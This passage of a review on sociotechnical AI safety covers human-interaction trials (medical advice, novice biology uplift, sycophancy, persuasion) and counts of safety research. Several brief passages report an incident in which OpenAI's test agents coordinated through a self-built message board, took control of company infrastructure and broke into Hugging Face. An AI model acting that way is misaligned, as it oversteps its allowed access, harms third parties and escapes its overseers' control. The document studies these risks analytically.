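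This applies to the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Their decision looks bad now, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts they had received and how many turned out to be harmless. The objection is weaker for 5 July, because by then responders had found that agents controlled part of the company's infrastructure, which was serious whatever the usual rate of false alarms.

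Kroll and colleagues do include one case with something like a comparison group, drawn from a US Navy programme that checks the quality of work on submarine hulls. They report that the only covered vessel lost in an accident was the USS Scorpion, whose overhaul the Navy had shortened by cutting safety-critical work. The submarines that did not sink provide the comparison, but one loss is too few to show that the shortened overhaul caused it.

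Near misses could provide more data, since they are more common than disasters. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with good safety records treat small irregularities as information, and that aviation and medicine protect staff who report them. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May was one such irregularity. With a record of how often agents had done similar things in other tests, and what happened next, the on-call staff in June could have compared the message board with earlier cases.

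## Experiments that test people together with AI systems

The sepsis example used an invented figure for how often doctors ignore an alarm. Researchers can measure such rates by giving people an AI system and recording what they do with it. Weidinger and colleagues call this kind of study evaluation at the human interaction layer. If tests of a model alone reliably predicted these results, analysts could leave users outside the system boundary.

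### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how people use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models identified the correct condition in 94.9 percent of medical scenarios on their own, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The models' own scores were therefore a very poor guide to what their users would achieve. The gap does not show that the chatbots left anyone worse off, because that depends on how people would have done without one.

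One explanation is that test questions pick out the relevant symptoms and describe them clearly, whereas a worried patient may be vague or understate the important one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which advised people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if family or friends played down the symptoms. A developer could write test messages the way patients do and look for such failures without recruiting any patients. Another remedy may be for the model to ask questions before giving advice, as a doctor would.

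Users with some medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. Nearly all the students had used LLMs before, and they probably knew which details to mention and which suggestions made sense.

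Even experts can trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to the same cases before and after they saw an LLM's advice. Physicians who were wrong switched to the correct answer 64 percent of the time when the LLM was right, but those who were right gave up the correct answer about 35 percent of the time when the LLM was wrong.

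Citations made physicians more willing to follow the LLM, whether its advice was right or wrong. When physicians thought a cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time instead of 34 percent, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. Whether this helps patients depends on how often the model is right. If a physician and a model disagree on 100 cases, one of them is right in each, and the model is right in 80, these rates imply that supporting citations gain about 34 correct answers and lose 11. If the model is right in only 40, they gain 17 and lose 34. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the source more generously, so the figures probably overstate the effect of adding citations.

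All these experiments used prepared cases, whereas *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without help from an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the LLM group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with the LLM, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Reviewers found no sign that the system had harmed patients.

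A small benefit would be hard to detect here because treatment rarely failed in either group. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off between measuring outcomes that clearly depend on the LLM, such as a diagnosis, and measuring outcomes that matter more to patients, such as survival, but also depend on many other factors.

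### Novices in a biology laboratory

People worry that models will give users too little help with medical questions and too much with biological weapons. LLMs outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, so a person with no training might use an LLM to learn dangerous skills. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone does with a model than without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are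 filters that block dangerous requests. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a list of goals, but had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the estimate of the LLMs' effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

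Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6 to roughly 12 percent. A rise of that size could matter a great deal to a government worried about rare attackers.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the control group. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that LLMs raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

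The novices had trouble getting useful help from the models, which often gave them the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. People with LLMs requested materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching it.

On written and computer-based tasks, novices gained much more from models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten novices did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks.

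Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice. In a written test, a user can submit the model's answer as it is, and does worse than the model only by prompting it poorly or changing its answer. Laboratory work also requires the user to carry out physical tasks, such as keeping cells alive, so a benchmark score is likely to overstate uplift most for this kind of work.

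### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then asking whether they are getting shorter. Both questions are likely to get an affirming reply. Sycophancy is easy to measure in a model, but only an experiment with people can show whether it distorts what they believe.

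*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models that are now at least a year old. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

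The one-sided choice of facts changed users' attitudes, while validation made the chatbot enjoyable. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts would therefore make the chatbot less pleasant without doing much to reduce how extreme users' attitudes become.

These effects came from chatbots that were set up to be agreeable or disagreeable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that the standard models in the same research had no effect on political attitudes. In their own experiment, in March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided at once or first chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes.

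The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not chatted. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

This is probably because even a biased adviser can mention something useful that a person had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had chatted were slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also told some of the chatbots to be more sycophantic. This weakened the effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. So sycophancy influenced people, but less than the information in the conversation did.

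The two experiments are compatible. People usually know what they think about a divisive political issue and may have heard the main arguments, so a chatbot that repeats one side adds little except confidence. Most people have never thought about how to divide $3 with a stranger who might not receive it, so a chatbot can add more. For the same reason, the later experiment is weak evidence about someone who asks a chatbot every night whether their marriage is failing.

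Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or were illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship than a conversation with a model designed not to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this comparison cannot show whether people would have behaved better with no AI at all. It is still the right comparison for a developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot.

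### Persuasion

A chatbot may also try to change someone's mind. Testing the model alone cannot measure this, because persuasion is a change in another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several kinds of human persuader between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the four studies, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

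The table shows how many points each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
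| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its messages had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The models were the same, so testing the model alone would not show how much of its persuasive power depends on the chat window around it.

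The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it makes, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI also made people feel less understood, so other explanations remain possible. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, so a company that wanted its persuasive chatbot to be honest could not rely on users to catch its errors.

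In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, though nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do.

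### What this means for the system boundary

Adding users to the analysis can make a risk look larger or smaller. A patient who cannot get the right diagnosis from a chatbot has much the same difficulty as a novice who cannot get a working laboratory method from one. This difficulty makes medical advice more dangerous than the model's score suggests, but it also makes weapons development harder. A model that was better at asking what the user needs would help both of them, so making a system easier to use does not always make it safer.

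"Sociotechnical" therefore should not be used to mean "worse than the model test suggests". The sycophancy experiments show why most clearly, because most experts drew the wrong conclusion about people's decisions from an accurate measurement of the chatbot's bias.

The boundary also has to include whatever people would use instead. Hong and colleagues' control group had YouTube, so their trial measured what LLMs add when people already have plenty of free instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with a human canvasser, which is the wrong comparison for a voter whom no canvasser would have contacted. Because the alternatives differ, the same model can add much more risk in one setting than in another.

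The difficulty people have in using a model offers less protection when they have less to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their own commands, so the attack did not depend on a novice's ability to carry out the steps. For such agents, testing the model with its tools may be a better guide to risk than a trial with users, although the breach also depended on how OpenAI had set up its test.

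### Slow effects, bystanders and newer models

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but many harms take longer to develop. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. Three weeks is still short compared with the time a hospital takes to stop training staff in a skill that software has taken over.

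A longer trial might still miss changes in institutions. A randomised trial measures an effect by comparing two groups, but both groups live in the same society. If persuasive chatbots made everyone equally distrustful of political messages, the trial would show no difference between the treated and untreated groups. Researchers can sometimes randomise whole clinics or towns, but they cannot randomise enough countries to study a national election or a labour market.

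Trials of single conversations also don't measure how many people would have them. If one voter in 100 talked to a campaign's chatbot and moved 13 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.13 points, before accounting for the effect fading or for rival campaigns using their own chatbots. The trial measures the 13-point shift, but the other numbers depend on budgets, platform rules and how many voters want to talk to a chatbot about politics.

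Experiments can easily overlook people who never use the system. When a chatbot persuades someone that they have nothing to apologise for, part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, whom Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not follow. The Kenyan trial did better because it recorded what happened to patients, although only the clinical officers used the LLM. Researchers can do this when they know in advance whom to follow, but that is harder to know with propaganda, for example.

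Trial results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, because models, software tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. A regulator who relied on the 5.2 percent figure in late 2026 would be using evidence about models more than a year old.

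Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model would be impractical, but a trial can show which quicker tests are informative. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more a chatbot's first reply favoured the user's leaning, the less the conversation brought people's views together. They then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average one, with no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Their result therefore probably applies to more than two models. Testing only first replies would fail if a new model influenced people in some other way, such as by remembering months of earlier conversations.

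## Counts of published research

Bo and colleagues observed that trials with human participants are rare in published work on AI safety. Counting papers can show what researchers study instead. It can also test the claim that researchers endorse a broad idea of AI safety but apply a narrow one, since publications record some of what they did. But counting "AI safety papers" requires deciding first which papers qualify, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that there is no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety.

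### What peer-reviewed safety papers study

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tested the common impression that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning and contain both a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more.

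Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then read the papers and kept 383. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, included no clear need for safe AI algorithms in their stated motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain.

They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk, building on a list from DeepMind. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which includes keeping a classifier accurate when some training examples are mislabeled. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including difficulty seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained proofs about agents that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that a very small fraction of the papers explicitly discussed extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

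These counts are better evidence than quotations from mission statements that a definition limited to catastrophe would exclude most peer-reviewed safety research. They are weaker evidence that the field is already sociotechnical. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which words appear together in the abstracts, the largest cluster concerned people, health, society and trust. But the largest category of methods was algorithms tested on data, so many papers seem to give social reasons for technical work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" as an open question.

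The review's rules also make some of these results more likely. "Robust" is the ordinary statistical word for a method that tolerates bad data, so a search for it will find many papers on noise. The rule against narrow applications probably removes studies of one hospital's alarm or one benefits office. Dobbe and other writers on system safety think safety research should happen in such studies. The review therefore cannot show how much of that research exists.

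### How the search terms affect the result

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a very different rule. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for any of 23 terms, which included "safety", "alignment" and "robustness" but also "bias", "fairness", "privacy" and "ethics". After an OpenAI model checked the matches, 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" remained, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

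The table applies both rules to four invented papers.

| Invented paper | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford test of gender bias in a language model's career advice | Excluded, unless it also uses a word such as "safe" or "robust" | Probably included, because "bias" is a search term |
| A robust image classifier that tolerates wrong labels, written with safety in mind | Included | Excluded, unless it mentions a language or generative model |
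| A study of how nurses at one hospital respond to an AI alarm | Probably excluded as too specific | Excluded, unless the alarm uses generative AI and an author works at one of the 11 institutions |
| A forum post on whether advanced AI would seek power | Excluded | Excluded |

None of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight types of risk is bias or unfairness, whereas Strauss and colleagues have a category called "Ethics and Bias". A minister who asked whether AI safety researchers study bias might conclude from the first study that they mostly do not, and from the second that they do. Neither team made a mistake, but each began its search with a different idea of what safety includes, and the results reflect that.

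Estimates of the field's size vary for the same reason. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier count from a Georgetown University research centre, defines the field as work on "unintended behavior in AI systems". A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a little over 15,000 safety papers out of more than 1.9 million on AI, or less than 1 percent. The share is about 12 percent in Strauss and colleagues' collection, which uses a broader definition and covers only generative AI research from leading institutions. The two figures therefore do not conflict, but someone could quote the lower one to argue that safety is neglected or the higher one to argue that it is doing well.

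Smaller choices also affect the totals. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes review papers and commentary as research, while other counts leave out surveys that contribute nothing new.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety publications has grown since 2016. Part of that growth may come from authors applying the word "safety" to more things, and using the same search terms every year does not correct for this. If Fearnley and Habli are right that the word has spread to new and milder harms, a search for "safe" in 2023 found papers that their authors would have described differently ten years earlier.

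### Research before and after release

Strauss and colleagues examined whether researchers study AI systems in everyday use. They conclude that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and that only university researchers still pay attention to ethics and bias. They belong to the AI Disclosures Project, and the finding supports their own recommendation to give outside researchers access to companies' data on deployed systems.

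To measure work on deployment, the researchers searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight high-risk topics. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
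| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors of fact or code | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these topics account for 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers. The percentages are shares of all generative AI research, including papers unrelated to safety, so they do not mean that only 4 percent of companies' safety research concerns deployment.

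The universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, so if both gave a topic equal attention, the universities would have about 2.3 times as many papers on it. Relative to their output, companies published far less than universities on medicine and misinformation, about as much on persuasion and similar behaviour, and about twice as much on hallucinations. The reason may be commercial, since customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, while misinformation often harms other people.

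The keyword searches probably undercount both groups. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentions only patients and doctors would not match. But some of the gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of search terms. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which many products rely on.

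The finding that companies concentrate on work before release is less secure, because it is partly built into the classification. Each paper could go into only one of eight categories, one of which was "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)". A paper on why chatbots flatter their users would count as research before release if the model classified it as alignment. Strauss and colleagues noticed that this had happened to several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, so they counted those topics separately.

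Two AI models estimated what share of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems in use. Their estimates ranged from 15 to 35 percent, and both models left many papers unclassified. The share was about the same for companies and universities, which suggests that the whole field neglects deployed systems.

Companies' papers were also cited much more often, an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for university papers. But a few famous papers have a large effect on such averages. Strauss and colleagues mention that their data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

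### What "social" means in alignment research

Some researchers use "sociotechnical" for work on models alone. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) define sociotechnical alignment as the challenge of specifying, modelling and evaluating socially desirable AI behaviour. They searched for work on it in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing.

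The review began with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords: "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "sociotechnical". Removing clusters of papers on other topics, such as code generation, left 790. Three people then read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 had a sociotechnical focus and dealt with text. Software grouped these by the words in their abstracts.

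| What the papers treat alignment as | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning and optimising preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals and cultures | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Being factual and consistent | 17 |

The 32 papers on safety constraints are mostly about making a model refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick it. The "social" part is typically a standard of acceptable behaviour, which researchers express as a set of harmful prompts, a list of requests to refuse or a scoring guide. The analysis can leave out the users, the company and the regulator. In the sense of "sociotechnical" that came from research on coal mines, this work is almost entirely technical, because researchers take the standard from society and study only the model.

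Dönmez and Falenska add that researchers often inherit these rules from existing datasets without checking whether they suit the people who will use the system. For instance, a developer might test a chatbot for Kenyan clinics with harmful prompts that American annotators wrote. The chatbot could score well by following the annotators' standards and still give advice that a Kenyan clinician considers dangerous.

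The number 32 does not measure how common safety research is, because "safety" was not among the seven keywords. A paper on blocking harmful requests got in only if it also used words such as "alignment" and "feedback". The description of what "social" means is also somewhat tentative, because Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture but only representative or unclear papers from the other groups. Their annotators most often labelled a paper's goal "underspecified", which suggests that the vagueness is widespread.

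### Who writes with whom

Even if two groups of researchers study different problems, they could still work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often they do. Its authors, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, built a network in which each point is a researcher and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. Their main measure is the share of links that stay within a group:

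$$H = \frac{L_{SS} + L_{EE}}{L_{SS} + L_{EE} + L_{SE}}$$

Here $L_{SS}$ is the number of links between safety researchers, $L_{EE}$ the number between ethics researchers, and $L_{SE}$ the number between the two groups.

For example, in an invented network of six people, Ana, Ben and Cal study safety, and each has written with the other two. Dee, Eli and Fay study ethics. Eli has written with both Dee and Fay, who have never written with each other. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together.

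Three links are within safety, two are within ethics and one is between the groups, so five of the six links, or 83 percent, stay within a group. If people chose co-authors at random, about 40 percent of links would stay within a group, because six of the 15 possible pairs among six people are within a group. The researchers in this network therefore favour co-authors from their own group. With two large groups of equal size, random choice would keep close to 50 percent of links within a group.

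The real network comes from the proceedings of 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and security from 2020 to 2025. According to the appendix of an earlier version of *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller wrote 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". An AI model then removed papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This reduced 102,329 papers to 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

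In the network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of links were between members of the same group. The figure was 73.5 percent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher because a link between the groups counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller do not give the chance value for this measure, but they report that the result is well above it.

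However, the way Roytburg and Miller label authors exaggerates the separation. They label each author by the keywords in that author's papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, each with a different partner, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If we label researchers by the majority of their papers, two co-authors will have the same label 62.5 percent of the time, although nobody prefers either field. Shuffling the labels at random, as Roytburg and Miller did to test their result, would give about 50 percent and make the difference look like evidence of a divide. A better test would compare two co-authors by labeling each using only the papers they wrote without the other.

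Roytburg and Miller also do not explain how they classified researchers who work on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent had matched keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some of these authors to one side. If each group contained only authors who published solely on its own subject, no paper could link the two groups.

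Their measure of distance is more informative. A researcher's co-authors are one step away, their co-authors' co-authors are two steps away, and so on. The table, from the earlier version, shows what share of pairs of researchers can be connected in a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
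| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were random, five steps would connect 21.5 percent of the mixed pairs, so the two groups are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. But at five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher than another ethics researcher. This looks more like one fairly tight group of safety researchers and a looser group of ethics researchers than two separate camps.

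Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the groups. In the invented network, every route between safety and ethics runs through Cal and Dee. In the real one, the 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the groups, and the top 5 percent lie on 88.1 percent. (The abstract mistakenly gives the second figure for papers instead of authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 percent. We therefore can't learn much about the divide between safety and ethics from this concentration, which would be almost as strong if the researchers were divided at random. When they instead rewired the links at random but kept each person's number of co-authors, the figures were 38.3 and 77.0 percent. Much of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and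 the rest depends on whom they write with.

The choice of keywords also affects these results. "Sociotechnical perspective" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list, so a paper that uses either phrase with "AI safety" counts as mixed. The method therefore counts sociotechnical safety research as work across two fields, although many of the people who do it would say they work in one. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of safety papers but only 80 percent of ethics papers, so the ethics group may be larger than it appears.

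### Work that the counts miss

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central places for discussing AI safety in certain communities. They also left out most preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. People who worry about extinction often publish in these places. Krueger and Critch, for example, both made their arguments about the field in online posts. The review can therefore show that extinction is a small part of peer-reviewed safety research, but not of what safety researchers think about.

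Roytburg and Miller's network leaves out journals and books, where lawyers and social scientists publish much of their work. Co-authorship also misses influence between people who don't write papers together. A safety researcher might redesign a test because of Selbst and colleagues' paper on abstraction traps, and the network would show no link. A study of citations could capture some of this influence, though people also cite papers they have barely read.

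Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned about research that companies keep to themselves. Companies can study logs of real conversations, reports of failures and the effects of product changes, and they have legal and commercial reasons not to publish what they find. Strauss and colleagues point to a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which may reflect a decision to share less with competitors. Their count excludes system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks at release. A low count of company papers on persuasion therefore means that the public has little research to read, but the companies may know much more.

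These four counts probably all omit Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the healthcare algorithm, one of the clearest demonstrations of a sociotechnical risk. The study came out in 2019, before three of the counts begin, and its title contains no word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align". The counts could easily miss a similar study published in a medical journal today.

The counts also go out of date quickly. Strauss and colleagues found very little company research on the safety of AI agents up to March 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside investigators published a detailed account of how the agents had cooperated. The subject may no longer be as neglected as it was in March 2025.

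## Workshops, interviews and surveys of researchers

Each count of publications depended on the counters' definition of AI safety. Researchers who organise a meeting on the subject reveal their own definitions, because they have to describe the subject and decide whom to invite. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups held meetings on "sociotechnical" safety and defined its scope differently.

### Present harms at FAccT

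In 2024, thirteen researchers organised a session called "What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?" at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Four of them worked at least partly for Google Research, and most of the others were at universities. The organisers included Dobbe, Rismani, Shelby and Kroll, whose papers contain much of the argument for looking beyond the model.

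The organisers described a research programme on "current, actual, societal harms" from AI systems. They wrote that AI safety is a social, organisational, political and cultural problem rather than a technical or mathematical one. They wanted to include system safety and studies of labour, which they said had received less attention than alignment and the control of existential risks. They also planned to connect existing technical tools to social risks in a structured way.

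This description combines a claim about which harms matter with a claim about what kind of problem they are. A researcher could accept that AI safety is an organisational problem and still study the organisations most likely to build a dangerous future system. The focus on actual harms also fits awkwardly with system safety, because engineers use hazard analysis to find harms before they happen. Perhaps the organisers meant to include hazards in systems people already use, even if those systems have not hurt anyone yet.

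The organisers do not seem to have published what participants concluded. *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University, restates the session's aims but gives no results. The session description therefore shows what thirteen people proposed, but it is unclear whether any participants disagreed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* comes closest to a sequel, because three of its four authors (Kroll, Andrew Smart and Abigail Jacobs) helped to organise the session. Kroll and colleagues write that AI safety ought to focus on harms happening now, which fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. They call this an argument about "jurisdiction", because they object to treating AI developers as the experts on what their products do to society. They compare these developers to Henry Ford and Robert Moses,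 who used their technical authority to control the social effects of what they built. They also ask, without answering, whether describing social harms in the language of safety engineering would leave out much of what activists and policymakers care about.

These three may not represent the other ten. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another organiser, has published a paper that distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI.

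### Stanford and Kioloa

The Stanford workshop of November 2023 had a broader scope. Seth Lazar and two colleagues at Stanford brought AI safety researchers and FATE researchers together to discuss present and future harms. Some speakers came from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* lists two OpenAI employees among those who responded to talks.

Several speakers looked beyond AI models. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut pointed out that technology with little or no AI, such as messaging services like WhatsApp, can work against people's interests. She proposed scoring the alignment between any two entities from 0 to 1, at every scale from large molecules to the biosphere. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford wanted safety frameworks to cover the supply chains behind AI hardware and developers' use of cheap labour from the Global South.

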